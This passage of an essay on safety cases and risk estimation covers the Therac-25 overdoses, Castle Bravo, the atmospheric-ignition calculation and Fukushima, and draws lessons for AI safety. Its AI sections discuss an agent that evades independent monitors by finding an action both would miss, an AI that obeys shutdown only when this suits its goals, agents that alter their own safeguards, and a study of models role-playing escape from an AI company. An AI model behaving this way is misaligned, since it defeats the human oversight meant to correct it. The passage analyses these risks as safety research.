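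Her reaction was normal for the job. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 malfunctions on some days. The Tyler operator testified that her instructors had told her about so many safety mechanisms that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible.

AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day, could not reproduce the malfunction, and suggested an electrical problem. An independent firm found none, and the hospital resumed treatment. Three weeks after the accident, the same operator made the same correction for another patient, with the same result. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with her at the console until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will. They had to type fast, which took Hager some practice. AECL's engineer couldn't reproduce the fault until Hager told him to hurry. Skilled operators were therefore the most likely to trigger it, and a slow,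 careful tester might never have found it.

### Blown fuses in Chicago

After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, investigated his centre's Therac-20. Its fuses and circuit breakers had been tripping ever since the centre acquired it, sometimes three times a week when a new class of students started, and then not for months. Borger found that the students were triggering the same software fault as at Tyler by editing the settings in unusual ways. The Therac-20's protective circuits had kept the beam off each time, so the fault had never hurt anyone.

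The Therac-20's blown fuses were early warnings, but the people replacing them saw them as a nuisance. AECL reused routines from the Therac-20 in the Therac-25, and its quality assurance manager apparently didn't know this until after the accidents. The software had looked safe through years of use because the Therac-20's interlocks prevented harm.

A company could make the same mistake with an AI agent whose every command needs a person's approval. After a year without an accident, the company might stop requiring approval. But the clean record is little evidence of how safe the agent is on its own unless somebody has counted the dangerous commands that people refused.

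### The counter fault

The last known overdose, at Yakima, Washington, in January 1987, had a different cause. While the operator finished setting up a treatment, one routine ran several hundred times, adding one to a counter each time. The program checked the turntable's position only when the counter was not zero. The counter was a single byte, which can hold only the numbers from 0 to 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check.

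The operator had turned the table to the mirror position to line up the patient. He then gave the "set" command during one of these passes. The command should have moved the table back for treatment, but the full beam came on with the mirror still in its path. AECL corrected the fault by setting the counter to a fixed value each time instead of adding one.

After the Tyler accidents, AECL had also planned broader changes, including a circuit to shut off the beam after a single abnormal pulse, whatever the software was doing. According to a regulator's report, AECL's quality assurance manager said these changes would have prevented the Yakima overdose too, but AECL had not installed them by then.

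### What AECL told the hospitals

A single treatment is typically about 200 rads (the rad is a unit of absorbed radiation). The estimates below are rough because the dose varied greatly between machines when clinics later simulated the faults.

| Accident | Estimated dose (rads) | Patient | AECL's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marietta, Georgia, June 1985 | 15,000–20,000, once or twice | Lost a breast and the use of an arm | Said the beam could not come on without being spread |
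| Hamilton, Ontario, July 1985 | 13,000–17,000 | Severe hip injury; died of cancer in November | Blamed a faulty switch |
| Yakima, December 1985 | Unknown, but lower than in 1987 | Skin ulcer and minor disability | Ruled out both the machine and operator error |
| Tyler, March 1986 | 16,500–25,000 | Paralysis; died after five months | Said an overdose was impossible |
| Tyler, April 1986 | Up to 25,000 | Died after three weeks | Confirmed the fault after Hager explained it |
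| Yakima, January 1987 | 8,000–10,000 | Died in April, already terminally ill | Found the counter fault |

AECL's confidence rested partly on a fault tree it produced in 1983, a diagram that traces an accident back to the failures that could cause it so that analysts can combine their probabilities. AECL put the chance that the computer would select the wrong mode at 4 in a billion, and the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion. Leveson and Turner found no justification for either figure. The analysis considered only hardware faults and random disturbances. It excluded programming errors, the kind of failure that later injured patients, on the grounds that testing had reduced them.

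After the Hamilton accident, AECL suspected one of the small switches that indicated the turntable's position. It never reproduced the suspected failure, and conceded in its final report on the accident that it could not be sure of the cause. It altered the switch system anyway and told hospitals that the hazard rate had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times. Four of the Therac-25's six overdoses happened after that change.

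This claim made the next accident harder to recognise. When a patient at Yakima developed striped burns that December, the staff considered her heating pad as a possible cause and X-rayed it. Their physicist later cited the 100,000-fold improvement as a reason they hadn't suspected the machine. Leveson and Turner guess that AECL got this figure by multiplying the switch's failure rate by those of other interlocks. If so, the calculation may have been right, but the switch fault probably hadn't caused the earlier accident.

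In a later safety analysis, AECL assumed one failure per 10,000 hours for every kind of software error. With eleven machines each running 2,000 hours a year, that rate implies about two failures a year, which is closer to what happened. But Leveson and Turner objected that using a single figure for all software errors made no more sense than using a single figure for every possible failure of a car.

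Several outsiders saw the danger early. Within weeks of the Marietta accident, the hospital's physicist, Tim Still, asked AECL whether the electron beam could come on without being spread. A consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended an independent sensor for the turntable in September 1985, and the Canadian radiation regulator asked for one in November. AECL did not agree to add one until 1987.

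Hospitals in the United States had no duty to report accidents, and AECL, the manufacturer, told the hospitals in Yakima and Tyler that it knew of no others. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared the machine for sale after AECL showed only that it was substantially equivalent to an existing product. The FDA declared the machine defective in May 1986, and in February 1987 had AECL advise hospitals to stop using it for routine treatment. By then the users had formed a group, and their meetings strongly influenced the final list of repairs. Outside checking worked once hospital physicists had a machine to experiment on and could share their findings, though AECL never let them see the source code.

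### Reliability is not safety

Leveson and Turner concluded that safety is "a quality of the system in which the software is used", not of the software itself. A single part can be reliable, meaning it is likely to do what its specification requires. The Therac-20 was safe despite a serious fault in its software. The Tyler hospital's Therac-25 was unsafe even though it had treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first accident.

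Leveson argues that accidents can occur even when every part meets its specification. The Therac-25 is an imperfect example, because its program contained plain coding errors. Leveson and Turner say this was unusual, and that most computer-related accidents come from mistaken or incomplete requirements, where the program does what its designers asked for in a situation they didn't consider. Leveson and Turner also doubt that removing errors one at a time would be enough, because "there will always be another bug".

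Her alternative, system safety, treats an accident as a loss of control over the whole system, including its operators and managers. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) describe the main technique in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They draw a diagram of who controls what and what information comes back. For each command, they ask what hazards could arise if someone fails to give it, gives it when they shouldn't, gives it at the wrong time, or keeps it up for the wrong length of time. Finally, they look for reasons any of these might happen.

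An analyst could have applied this to the Therac-25's "proceed" key without knowing about either software fault. Pressing the key is unsafe if the patient has already had a full dose. An operator might still press it if the display showed too low a dose, which could happen because the detectors read low in a very intense beam. That reasoning leads to a better detector or an automatic cut-off, and either would protect against faults that nobody has found.

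In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied this and related methods to a hypothetical AI company whose agents write its code. In one scenario, monitoring raises an alarm and staff correctly decide to stop an agent, but their approval procedure takes so long that the agent does the damage first. No part has failed, and testing the model alone would not reveal the problem.

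### Dobbe's criticism of AI safety

Roel Dobbe, of Delft University of Technology, thinks AI researchers are repeating the confusion between reliability and safety. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) responds to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in which 96 experts surveyed the evidence. The report defined safety mainly by a model's outputs and found that no method could reliably prevent even overtly unsafe ones. Dobbe argues that more reliable outputs are neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. An accurate facial recognition system can help a malicious user persecute people. A weather model can be wrong without endangering an aircraft, because pilots train for sudden changes and get fresh measurements.

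Dobbe also applies Leveson's "curse of flexibility" to AI. Software has no physical limit like the strength of steel in a bridge, so companies keep adding functions and patching the resulting problems until nobody understands the whole system. He considers large generative models the extreme case. He calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron and suggests that many safety-critical settings would do better with simpler, specialised models. *Unsafe at any AUC* makes the wider claim that the AI industry has yet to learn from several such disasters.

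The Therac-25 accidents support Dobbe's view of how to install AI in a hospital or a power station, where designers can identify the hazards and put independent safeguards around the model. His argument is weaker as a case against studying the model itself, because developers sell one model for use in thousands of systems they will never see. A fault in the model is carried into all of those systems, as the editing fault was carried from one Therac to the next.

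### When the hazard is the model's own aim

Researchers who worry about misalignment could also reply that they already accept Leveson's distinction between reliability and safety. In Russell's example, a household robot cooks the family's cat while working properly. A more reliable robot with the same aim would be more dangerous, and it would be odd to call its behaviour a malfunction, although the *International AI Safety Report* lists loss of control under malfunctions. The hazard here comes from the model's aim, so developers have to study the model to find it.

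System safety can represent an AI whose goals differ from those its designers intended. Barrett and colleagues include one that obeys a shutdown command only when doing so doesn't interfere with its goals. They point out that the method already deals with people, who can also deceive, though an AI might do so faster and on a larger scale. But showing a wrong goal on a diagram does not correct it, and they say their work does not try to solve alignment. They also leave open whether the framework would apply to superintelligence.

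Carlucci and colleagues found a related limit in one of their methods, which assumes that people and machines vary because they are doing their best in imperfect conditions. An agent that deliberately evaded its monitors would break that assumption. The arithmetic behind defence in depth would also fail, because it gives the chance that two independent monitors both miss a harmful action chosen at random. The agent could instead search for an action that both would miss, and it may need to find only one.

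The Therac-20's circuits would have kept the beam off regardless of why the command was wrong, and similar limits can restrain an AI whose aims nobody has verified. But the Therac's software could not rewire those circuits. Carlucci and colleagues consider agents that can change their developer's code and infrastructure, and perhaps the systems used to train and evaluate them. A safeguard can restrain such an agent in the same way only if the agent cannot alter it.

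## Castle Bravo, 1954: a calculation that left out a reaction

AECL's tiny accident probabilities for the Therac-25 left out programming errors. American weapons physicists had also relied on calculations that might have left something out, with far more at stake. During the Second World War, they correctly concluded that an atomic bomb would not set fire to the atmosphere. On 1 March 1954, they tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. They expected an explosion equal to about 6 million tons of TNT (6 megatons), but it reached 15 megatons.

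In 2024 two physicists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, reported that the usual explanation is false. Most accounts blame a nuclear reaction that the designers had left out.

### The lithium-7 story

A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to heat and compress a second fuel until its light nuclei fuse. Bravo's second fuel was a solid compound of lithium and deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Deuterium fuses most easily with tritium, a still heavier form, which the bomb made as it exploded, when neutrons split lithium-6 nuclei into helium and tritium. According to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, lithium-6 made up 40 per cent of the lithium in the bomb. The rest was lithium-7, which, in the usual account, the designers treated as nearly inert.

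Fast neutrons can also split lithium-7 into helium, tritium and a slower neutron, which can then split lithium-6. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, explain that neutrons as fast as those from fusion produce about ten times as much tritium from lithium-7 as from lithium-6. On the day of the test, a journal published a Los Alamos estimate for part of this reaction that was about a seventh of the modern value. By July the laboratory had a figure close to today's.

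The lithium-7 explanation came from people who were there, including Harold Agnew, who worked on the next bomb in the series and later directed Los Alamos. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Harold Agnew's Interview (1994)*, he said his colleagues missed the reaction "entirely" because their measuring technique could not detect low-energy reactions.

But when Bates and Chadwick ran the laboratory's modern computer codes, lithium-7 did not add much to Bravo's yield. They asked the rival weapons laboratory at Livermore to check, and its codes gave a similar result. Bates and Chadwick suspect that the designers misjudged how the bomb's materials behaved under extreme heat and pressure, but think the real cause may never be fully known.

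Their paper states this result without showing the calculation, and it doesn't discuss the next test, Castle Romeo. Agnew said that bomb used unenriched lithium, which is more than 90 per cent lithium-7. Romeo produced 11 megatons, three times the prediction according to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article. The paper leaves that excess unexplained. Still, agreement between two laboratories' codes is better evidence about Bravo than a recollection forty years later. The designers did handle lithium-7 crudely, but the omission was probably not what made Bravo so powerful, and seventy years later physicists can still only guess why the prediction failed.

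### The fallout

*Castle Bravo Fifty Years of Legend and Lore* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013) disputes another part of the story. Kunkle and Ristvet worked for Los Alamos and the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, so they were not neutral, but they cite the test organisers' records. Eleven days before the explosion, the designers sent the organisers an upper limit on the yield, "which is not expected but should be allowed for in safety considerations". Kunkle and Ristvet say this limit was at least 15 megatons, although Nuclear Weapon Archive gives the estimated range as only 4 to 8. William Ogle, who led the scientific group, had used an even higher limit of his own to set the distances for aircraft, which may have saved lives.

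The forecast of where the fallout would land was a worse failure. The scientists had little data. One estimate scaled up the fallout from a Nevada test more than 10,000 times smaller than Bravo, and it showed the inhabited islands well clear of danger. At the midnight briefing before the test, the commanders specifically discussed Rongelap, an inhabited atoll to the east, and concluded that no fallout should reach it even with the least favourable wind at 10,000 feet.

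That wind made no difference. Most of the radioactive debris rose into the stratosphere and came down on Rongelap from there, and the forecasters had not properly accounted for fallout from that height. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that the islands would have been contaminated even at the expected yield, citing a 7-megaton bomb later in the series that produced a cloud almost as large.

About 665 islanders received excessive doses of radiation. In 1952 the organisers had moved the people of Ujelang atoll before a 10-megaton test, because nobody knew how the fallout from such a large bomb would behave. They did not evacuate Rongelap until two days after Bravo, or Utirik until the day after that. They never evacuated Ailuk, where about 400 people lived, although ships were available. The estimated dose there was 13 roentgens, more than three times the limit for the organisers' own staff.

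Fallout also covered a Japanese tuna boat, the Lucky Dragon, with 23 men aboard. The boat was about 85 miles (137 km) from the explosion, outside the official danger area, which the Americans had drawn mainly to keep foreign observers away. Its radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. Some American doctors blamed his treatment, which included dozens of transfusions, rather than the radiation, but he was being treated because of the fallout. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* credits the public outcry with contributing to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere.

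### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

The earlier calculation began in 1942, when the physicist Edward Teller asked a small group at Berkeley whether the heat of an atomic bomb might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. If fusion released energy faster than the hot air lost it, the reaction could spread around the world. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* prints a 1991 interview with Hans Bethe, who led the wartime project's theoretical division. Bethe recalled that he worked on the problem and found such a reaction "just incredibly unlikely". Emil Konopinski then studied it in more detail at Los Alamos.

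Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a 1946 report, which Los Alamos National Laboratory has since released. They compared the rate at which fusing nitrogen adds energy to the air with the rate at which the hot air loses energy as radiation. Electrons emit this radiation as they swerve past nuclei, and it escapes because air is transparent to it. The reaction can sustain itself only if the gain exceeds the loss.

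The three physicists did not know how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they adopted a policy of "exaggerating the dangers". They assumed that nuclei reacted whenever they collided hard enough, and that each reaction released 17.7 million electronvolts, a high figure for the likely reactions. They also assumed that all this energy stayed where it was produced. Even with these assumptions, they calculated that the air would lose energy faster than it gained it at every temperature. The margin was narrowest at around 100 billion degrees, where the loss was about 1.6 times the gain.

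No bomb could have heated enough air to 100 billion degrees. The physicists calculated that the reaction would need a hot sphere about 57 metres in radius, because in a smaller one the particles carrying the energy would escape. Heating the nuclei in such a sphere to that temperature would take more than 20,000 megatons, over a thousand times Bravo's yield. In a larger sphere, the electrons would also lose energy by colliding with escaping radiation.

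Still, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller concluded that further work was "highly desirable" because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. Later measurements showed that nitrogen fuses at most about half as readily as they had assumed.

The story's most famous number is much less reliable than the physics. In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck interviewed Arthur Compton, who had been Oppenheimer's superior in 1942. According to Horgan, Buck reported that Compton approved the first atomic test after calculating the odds of catastrophe at slightly less than one in three million. In other versions, he would have accepted odds of up to three in a million, nine times as high. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) calls the story apocryphal and gives his limit as 3 in 100,000, ten times higher again. Bethe replied that Buck had "completely misunderstood"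 Compton and that there had been no chance of igniting the atmosphere. The 1946 report gives only the ratio of energy lost to energy gained, not a probability.

### One right and one wrong

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord paired the two calculations in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. The physicists had got one right and one wrong. He thought this record far too poor to stake humanity's future on, though he did not conclude that the chance of the atmosphere igniting had been even.

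The two cases show that excellent physicists can be badly wrong about a bomb even when they know lives depend on it. Two famous cases aren't a representative sample, so they can't give an error rate. The questions also differed, since predicting Bravo's yield required a best estimate, whereas the atmosphere was safe as long as energy losses exceeded gains by any amount. An error as large as Bravo's, a factor of 2.5, would have eliminated the 1.6 margin but not the thousandfold shortfall in energy. If Kunkle and Ristvet are right about the upper limit, Bravo's yield also stayed within the designers' safety bound.

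The fallout forecast is a better comparison for the ignition calculation, since both were arguments that people would be safe. The physicists who studied ignition used pessimistic values for every quantity they were unsure of, and their energy balance applied at any temperature. Pessimistic inputs can't make up for a model that leaves out the main source of danger, and the forecasters were pessimistic about a wind that turned out not to matter but wrong about the stratosphere.

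### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, had already put this problem into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. The catastrophe can happen with the argument sound or with it flawed, so its total probability is the sum of the two:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

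P(X | A) is the chance of catastrophe *given that the argument is sound*, and it is the only term a safety report normally estimates. Suppose a report puts it at one in a billion, but the report has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. The case where the report is sound contributes just under one in a billion to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed contributes one in a million. The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the reported risk.

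With the same two assumptions about flaws, other reported risks give these totals:

| Risk in the report | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 1 in 100 |
| 1 in a million | About 2 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | About 1 in a million |
| Impossible | 1 in a million |

The correction hardly matters for ordinary risks, but it makes up almost all of the estimate for very small ones. Refining the original calculation from one in a billion to one in a trillion would barely change the total. A second argument for safety would help much more. If it also had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, independently of the first, the chance that both were flawed would be one in a million, and the total risk would fall to about two in a billion. As with the two safeguards at the fuel depot, that gain disappears if both arguments rest on the same mistake.

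### Where the numbers could come from

Ord and colleagues suggest several ways to estimate how often arguments are flawed. One study estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all journals were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. Hospital staff, who have every reason to be careful, get drug doses wrong about 1 to 2 per cent of the time. Based on such figures, Ord and colleagues think 1 in 1,000 is a reasonable estimate of the chance of a mistake in each simple calculation. They recommend estimating separately the chances that the theory is adequate, that the model applies it properly, and that the arithmetic is correct. They give Bravo as an example of a failed model and blame lithium-7. The new calculations suggest that the model did fail, but for a different reason.

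They also examined a safety argument for a particle accelerator at Brookhaven, in New York State. Some people feared it might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth, and one analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion per year. The analysis needed about 30 steps. Even with a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the reported risk.

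The analysis had a flaw, which the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005, when the accelerator had been running for five years. The Earth's long survival is weaker evidence than it seems, since nobody would be around to observe a planet that had been destroyed. But a flaw in a safety argument does not mean that the danger is real, and when they corrected this one, their upper limit on the risk was one in a trillion per year, lower than the original.

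This is why P(X | not A) is the hardest input to estimate. Retraction rates can't be used to estimate it, because they measure how often arguments fail, not what happens when they do. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what the value should be for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, so they worked backwards from an acceptable risk. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, and its safety report had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. Anyone who called the collider safe based on that report alone would have to defend a figure like this.

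Physicists may be right that a theory rules some things out, but they could still have applied the theory incorrectly. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist who helped write the collider's safety analysis spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. The theory may imply a probability that low, but the chance that someone misapplied it is higher.

A more serious worry is that the formula could rule out every action, since no one can prove that even dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that without a plausible mechanism, dropping the pencil is no more likely to cause a disaster than holding on to it. This answer helps less with a new technology, where people disagree about which mechanisms are plausible.

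### A "Compton constant" for AI

In May 2025 Tegmark called on AI companies to make a calculation like the one attributed to Compton. According to the Guardian report preserved in News Sniffer's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, he and three MIT students proposed the name "Compton constant" for the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. Tegmark said it was not enough for companies to say "we feel good about it". He hoped that having several companies calculate the figure by an agreed method would create political pressure for safety measures. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations* reported that his own estimate of that probability was 90 per cent.

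In the students' paper, Engels and colleagues attempted such a calculation. They had language models play four games in which one model tries to deceive or escape and another tries to stop it, then fitted curves to the results to estimate how often weaker AI systems could oversee a stronger one. They measured ability on a scale like the one used in chess, where a player 400 points ahead should score about 91 per cent. With a 400-point gap, the estimated success rate for oversight was 52 per cent in a debating game and 9 per cent in a simulated escape from an AI company. They acknowledge that role-playing an escape is very different from carrying one out.

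Ord's formula also applies to alarming estimates. If there is a 50 per cent chance that the model behind the 90 per cent estimate is inadequate, and the true risk in that case is 10 per cent, the overall risk is 50 per cent. The calculation shows only how much the answer depends on trust in the model, and nobody has much basis for either assumption.

The main objection to a Compton constant is that AI has no theory from which to calculate one. Konopinski and his colleagues could list the nuclear reactions that mattered in air, and the laws of physics limited how much energy each could release. AI researchers have no complete list of the ways a system could escape control, and no measured quantity with a known safe limit. Price replies to a similar objection that the difference is one of degree. The Challenger engineers had no large trials either, and people who manage risks often have to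 use rough probabilities from experts because doing nothing is also a choice.

Price is right that a decision can't wait for a theory, but giving a rough expert judgement the name of a physical constant could make it look like a calculation. Compton's supposed figure has circulated for decades in versions that differ by a factor of 90.

The demand could still be useful if companies had to publish the argument along with the number. Ord and colleagues recommend that other people reproduce a calculation independently, and that one team defend it while another attacks it. They also suggest testing a model on smaller, more common accidents. With nuclear reactors, for example, people can compare predicted accident rates with observed ones. An AI company could predict how often its agents would evade monitoring in minor ways, then compare that prediction with how often they do.

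None of this would justify a very low risk estimate soon. Suppose a company put the risk of losing control of its next system at less than one in a million, and outsiders thought its argument had a 10 per cent chance of being flawed. For the company's claim to be true, the risk would have to be below 1 in 100,000 even if the argument was flawed. The original argument could not support that figure, so the company would need a separate reason to believe it.

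## Fukushima, 2011: predicted and observed rates of reactor accidents

Nuclear engineers have published estimates of the probability of rare accidents since the 1950s, and power reactors have now run long enough for a rough check of those estimates. The latest meltdowns began on 11 March 2011 at Fukushima Daiichi, a plant on Japan's north-east coast owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). The cores of three of the plant's six reactors melted within four days. TEPCO had estimated the chance of serious core damage there at about one in a million per reactor per year.

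### One wave

At 2:46 p.m. a magnitude 9 earthquake struck off the coast. Reactors 1, 2 and 3 were running, and their control rods stopped the chain reaction as designed. The fuel kept producing heat, as it had at Three Mile Island, so the plant still needed electricity to cool it. The earthquake had cut the power lines, but the emergency diesel generators started.

About 50 minutes later, a tsunami 14 to 15 metres high reached the plant. The original designers had allowed for a wave of about 3 metres, and TEPCO had later raised the figure to about 6. The ground around reactors 1 to 4 was 10 metres above sea level. Most of the generators were in basements, along with much of the switchgear that distributed their power and some of the batteries meant to take over if the generators failed. The flood left only one of the thirteen generators working. It belonged to reactor 6, and operators used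 it to cool reactor 5 as well, so neither melted down.

The first four reactors had several sources of power, but all of these sources depended on the basements staying dry, much as both safeguards at the fuel depot depended on one float. IAEA experts who visited later in 2011 concluded that the plant had too little defence in depth against tsunamis.

TEPCO's one-in-a-million estimate had two gaps, according to the National Academies' *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, an appendix to an American study of the accident. The analysts considered only failures that began inside the plant, which excluded earthquakes and tsunamis. They also studied each reactor separately, and assumed that a reactor that lost all power could draw electricity from its neighbour. The estimate may have been accurate for the failures it covered, but like AECL's figures for the Therac-25, it left others out.

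### The 2008 calculation

TEPCO had a warning about the wave three years earlier. The company began reviewing tsunami risks after an earthquake damaged another of its plants in 2007. In March 2008 a subsidiary calculated that a wave of up to 15.7 metres could hit Fukushima, according to Claims Journal's *Japan Court Acquits Utility Executives in Fukushima Disaster* (2023). The calculation drew on a 2002 government assessment of earthquake risks, as World Nuclear News' *Court clears three former Tepco executives* explains.

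TEPCO considered new defences, then asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the question further. It took no precautions while it waited, and the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), did not press it to act, according to a summary of the IAEA's findings reposted by ICSF, an organisation that supports fishing communities. TEPCO gave NISA the 15.7-metre figure on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

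Japanese courts have disagreed about whether this was negligent. In 2022, a Tokyo court ordered four former executives to pay TEPCO 13 trillion yen (about $99 billion) in a shareholder lawsuit. The shareholders had asked for over 23 trillion yen to cover what TEPCO had spent on compensation, decontamination and dismantling the plant, Nuclear Engineering International reported. The Tokyo High Court overturned the award in 2025 because it considered the tsunami unforeseeable, according to JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling*. Three executives also faced criminal charges over the deaths of hospital patients during the evacuation. A court acquitted them in 2019, and TerraDaily reported in March 2025 that the Supreme Court had finalized the acquittals of the two surviving men.

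TEPCO said in 2012 that the tsunami had far exceeded all previous knowledge. *Reflections on the TEPCO Trial* contrasts this claim with a reply from Mark Ramseyer, a Harvard law professor, who pointed out that huge tsunamis regularly hit the Sanriku coast. His example is a little unfair because Sanriku is well north of the plant, but TEPCO also had a tsunami calculation for its own site.

The courts had to decide whether particular people were to blame, and a manager may not be to blame for doubting an uncertain calculation. An engineer deciding whether to protect a basement can act on much weaker evidence. Even if the 2008 calculation had only a 1 in 10 chance of being right, watertight doors and a generator on higher ground would have been worth their small cost. They would also have helped despite the errors in the calculation's details. The real earthquake was far larger than the subsidiary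 had assumed, so a sea wall built to the calculation's specifications might not have kept the water out.

### The regulator

The Japanese parliament appointed its own commission, chaired by the medical scientist Kiyoshi Kurokawa. Its 2012 report called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster" and blamed collusion between TEPCO, the regulators and the government. The commission found that NISA and TEPCO had both known since 2006 that a tsunami above ground level could cut off all power at Fukushima. It also found that regulators had told the companies they didn't need to prepare for a long blackout, and had then asked them to write the justification for that decision.

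NISA belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, an arrangement similar to the Soviet one before 1984. According to the National Academies, NISA left probabilistic risk assessment to the companies' discretion in 2003 and had no specialists in the subject. Its inspectors had the legal power to see TEPCO's estimate, but they lacked the expertise to find the gap in it and had little reason to look for one.

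In the IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, director general Yukiya Amano blamed a widespread assumption in Japan that an accident on this scale was "simply unthinkable". TEPCO's own engineers, Souma, Imai and colleagues (2026), list inadequate protection against tsunamis as the first lesson of the accident, followed by inadequate preparations for restoring power and cooling.

Japan replaced NISA in 2012 with a more independent regulator, which requires the companies to repeat their risk assessments every five years.

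### The prediction of 1975

One plant's bad estimate is weak evidence of how well nuclear engineers estimate risk in general. A better test is the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), the first comprehensive probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear power. Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at MIT, directed the study, which took about 60 people three years.

American commercial reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year is a reactor-year) without a meltdown. This record was too short to measure the risk directly and could only rule out a rate above about 1 in 67 per reactor-year, with 95 per cent confidence. An earlier government study, from 1957, had relied on a poll of experts. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the experts put the chance of a major release of radioactivity at around one in a million per reactor-year,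 and officials conceded that "no one knows now or will ever know the exact magnitude".

Rasmussen's team instead listed events that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe, and traced how each one could get past the safeguards and end in a meltdown. The chances of all these paths added up to about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. Most meltdowns would kill few people, so the team calculated that 100 reactors would give an average American a 1 in 5 billion chance of dying in a reactor accident each year, compared with 1 in 4,000 for a car accident.

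The team thought its accident probabilities could be wrong by a factor of five in either direction, but critics thought the uncertainty was much greater. In 1977 the NRC set up an outside review under the physicist Harold Lewis, which concluded that the study had greatly understated its margins of error. According to the NRC's own history of the episode, limited data had made the calculations uncertain, but the team had presented them with an assurance that hid this. In January 1979, ten weeks before the accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. In a memo titled *Staff Actions Regarding Risk Assessment Review Group Report* (Chilk, 1979), its secretary instructed staff to send out the study only with the critical review attached.

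Rasmussen's team identified the dangers more accurately than it estimated the overall risk. At the time, regulators worried most about the sudden rupture of a large pipe. The team found that small leaks, operators' mistakes, backup feedwater systems and single causes that disabled several safeguards could matter more. At Three Mile Island, a small leak through a stuck valve led to a meltdown because operators misread it. A power company could have learned something useful from the study's accident scenarios even if it had ignored the overall estimate.

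### Three accidents or five

By March 2011 the world's power reactors had run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years, and five cores had melted: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is one melted core per 2,900 reactor-years, about seven times the predicted rate of 1 in 20,000. At the predicted rate, the expected number would have been 0.7, and the chance of five or more about 1 in 1,000.

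But this last figure is correct only if the five meltdowns were independent, and the three at Fukushima had one cause. If those three had been independent, the predicted chance of three particular reactors melting down in the same year would have been 1 in 8 trillion. Counting Fukushima as a single accident gives three accidents in 14,500 reactor-years, or 1 in 4,800. At the predicted rate, the chance of at least three is nearly 4 per cent, which makes the result unlikely but not extraordinary.

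The range of rates that fit the record can be worked out in the same way:

- If the expected number of accidents is 0.62, the chance of seeing three or more is 2.5 per cent. This corresponds to a rate of about 1 in 23,000.
- If the expected number is 8.8, the chance of seeing three or fewer is 2.5 per cent. This corresponds to a rate of about 1 in 1,700.

The 95 per cent range therefore runs from 1 in 23,000 to 1 in 1,700, and the prediction of 1 in 20,000 is only just inside it.

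An estimate of how often reactors melt should count all five cores, because each was a lost reactor. To test whether bad luck could explain the difference from the prediction, we should count the three accidents instead, because they are the only independent pieces of evidence.

Several analysts published counts of their own after Fukushima. The NRC later compared them:

| Analyst | Accidents counted | Rate per reactor-year |
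|---|---|---|
| Cochran (2011) | 11, including damage to older and experimental reactors | 1 in 1,300 |
| Cochran (2011), only reactors with containments like Fukushima's | 3, all at Fukushima | 1 in 600 |
| Cochran (2012) | 6, excluding the doubtful cases | 1 in 2,600 |
| Lelieveld and colleagues (2012) | 4, at Chernobyl and Fukushima | 1 in 5,000, after a downward adjustment |
| Kaiser (2012) | 3, with Fukushima as one | 1 in 5,000 |

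Kaiser's 95 per cent range was almost the same as the one above. The estimates in the table differ mostly because the analysts counted different events as accidents and grouped the reactors differently.

The NRC objected to dividing accidents by reactor-years because this treats all reactors as interchangeable, although designs, sites and operators differ. Its review of American plants found estimates that differed by more than a factor of ten. The method also treats a reactor of 1975 as equivalent to one of 2011, despite the changes that owners made after Three Mile Island. The NRC therefore prefers to assess each plant separately, though it accepts that analysts should re-examine their methods if these assessments differ greatly from the world record.

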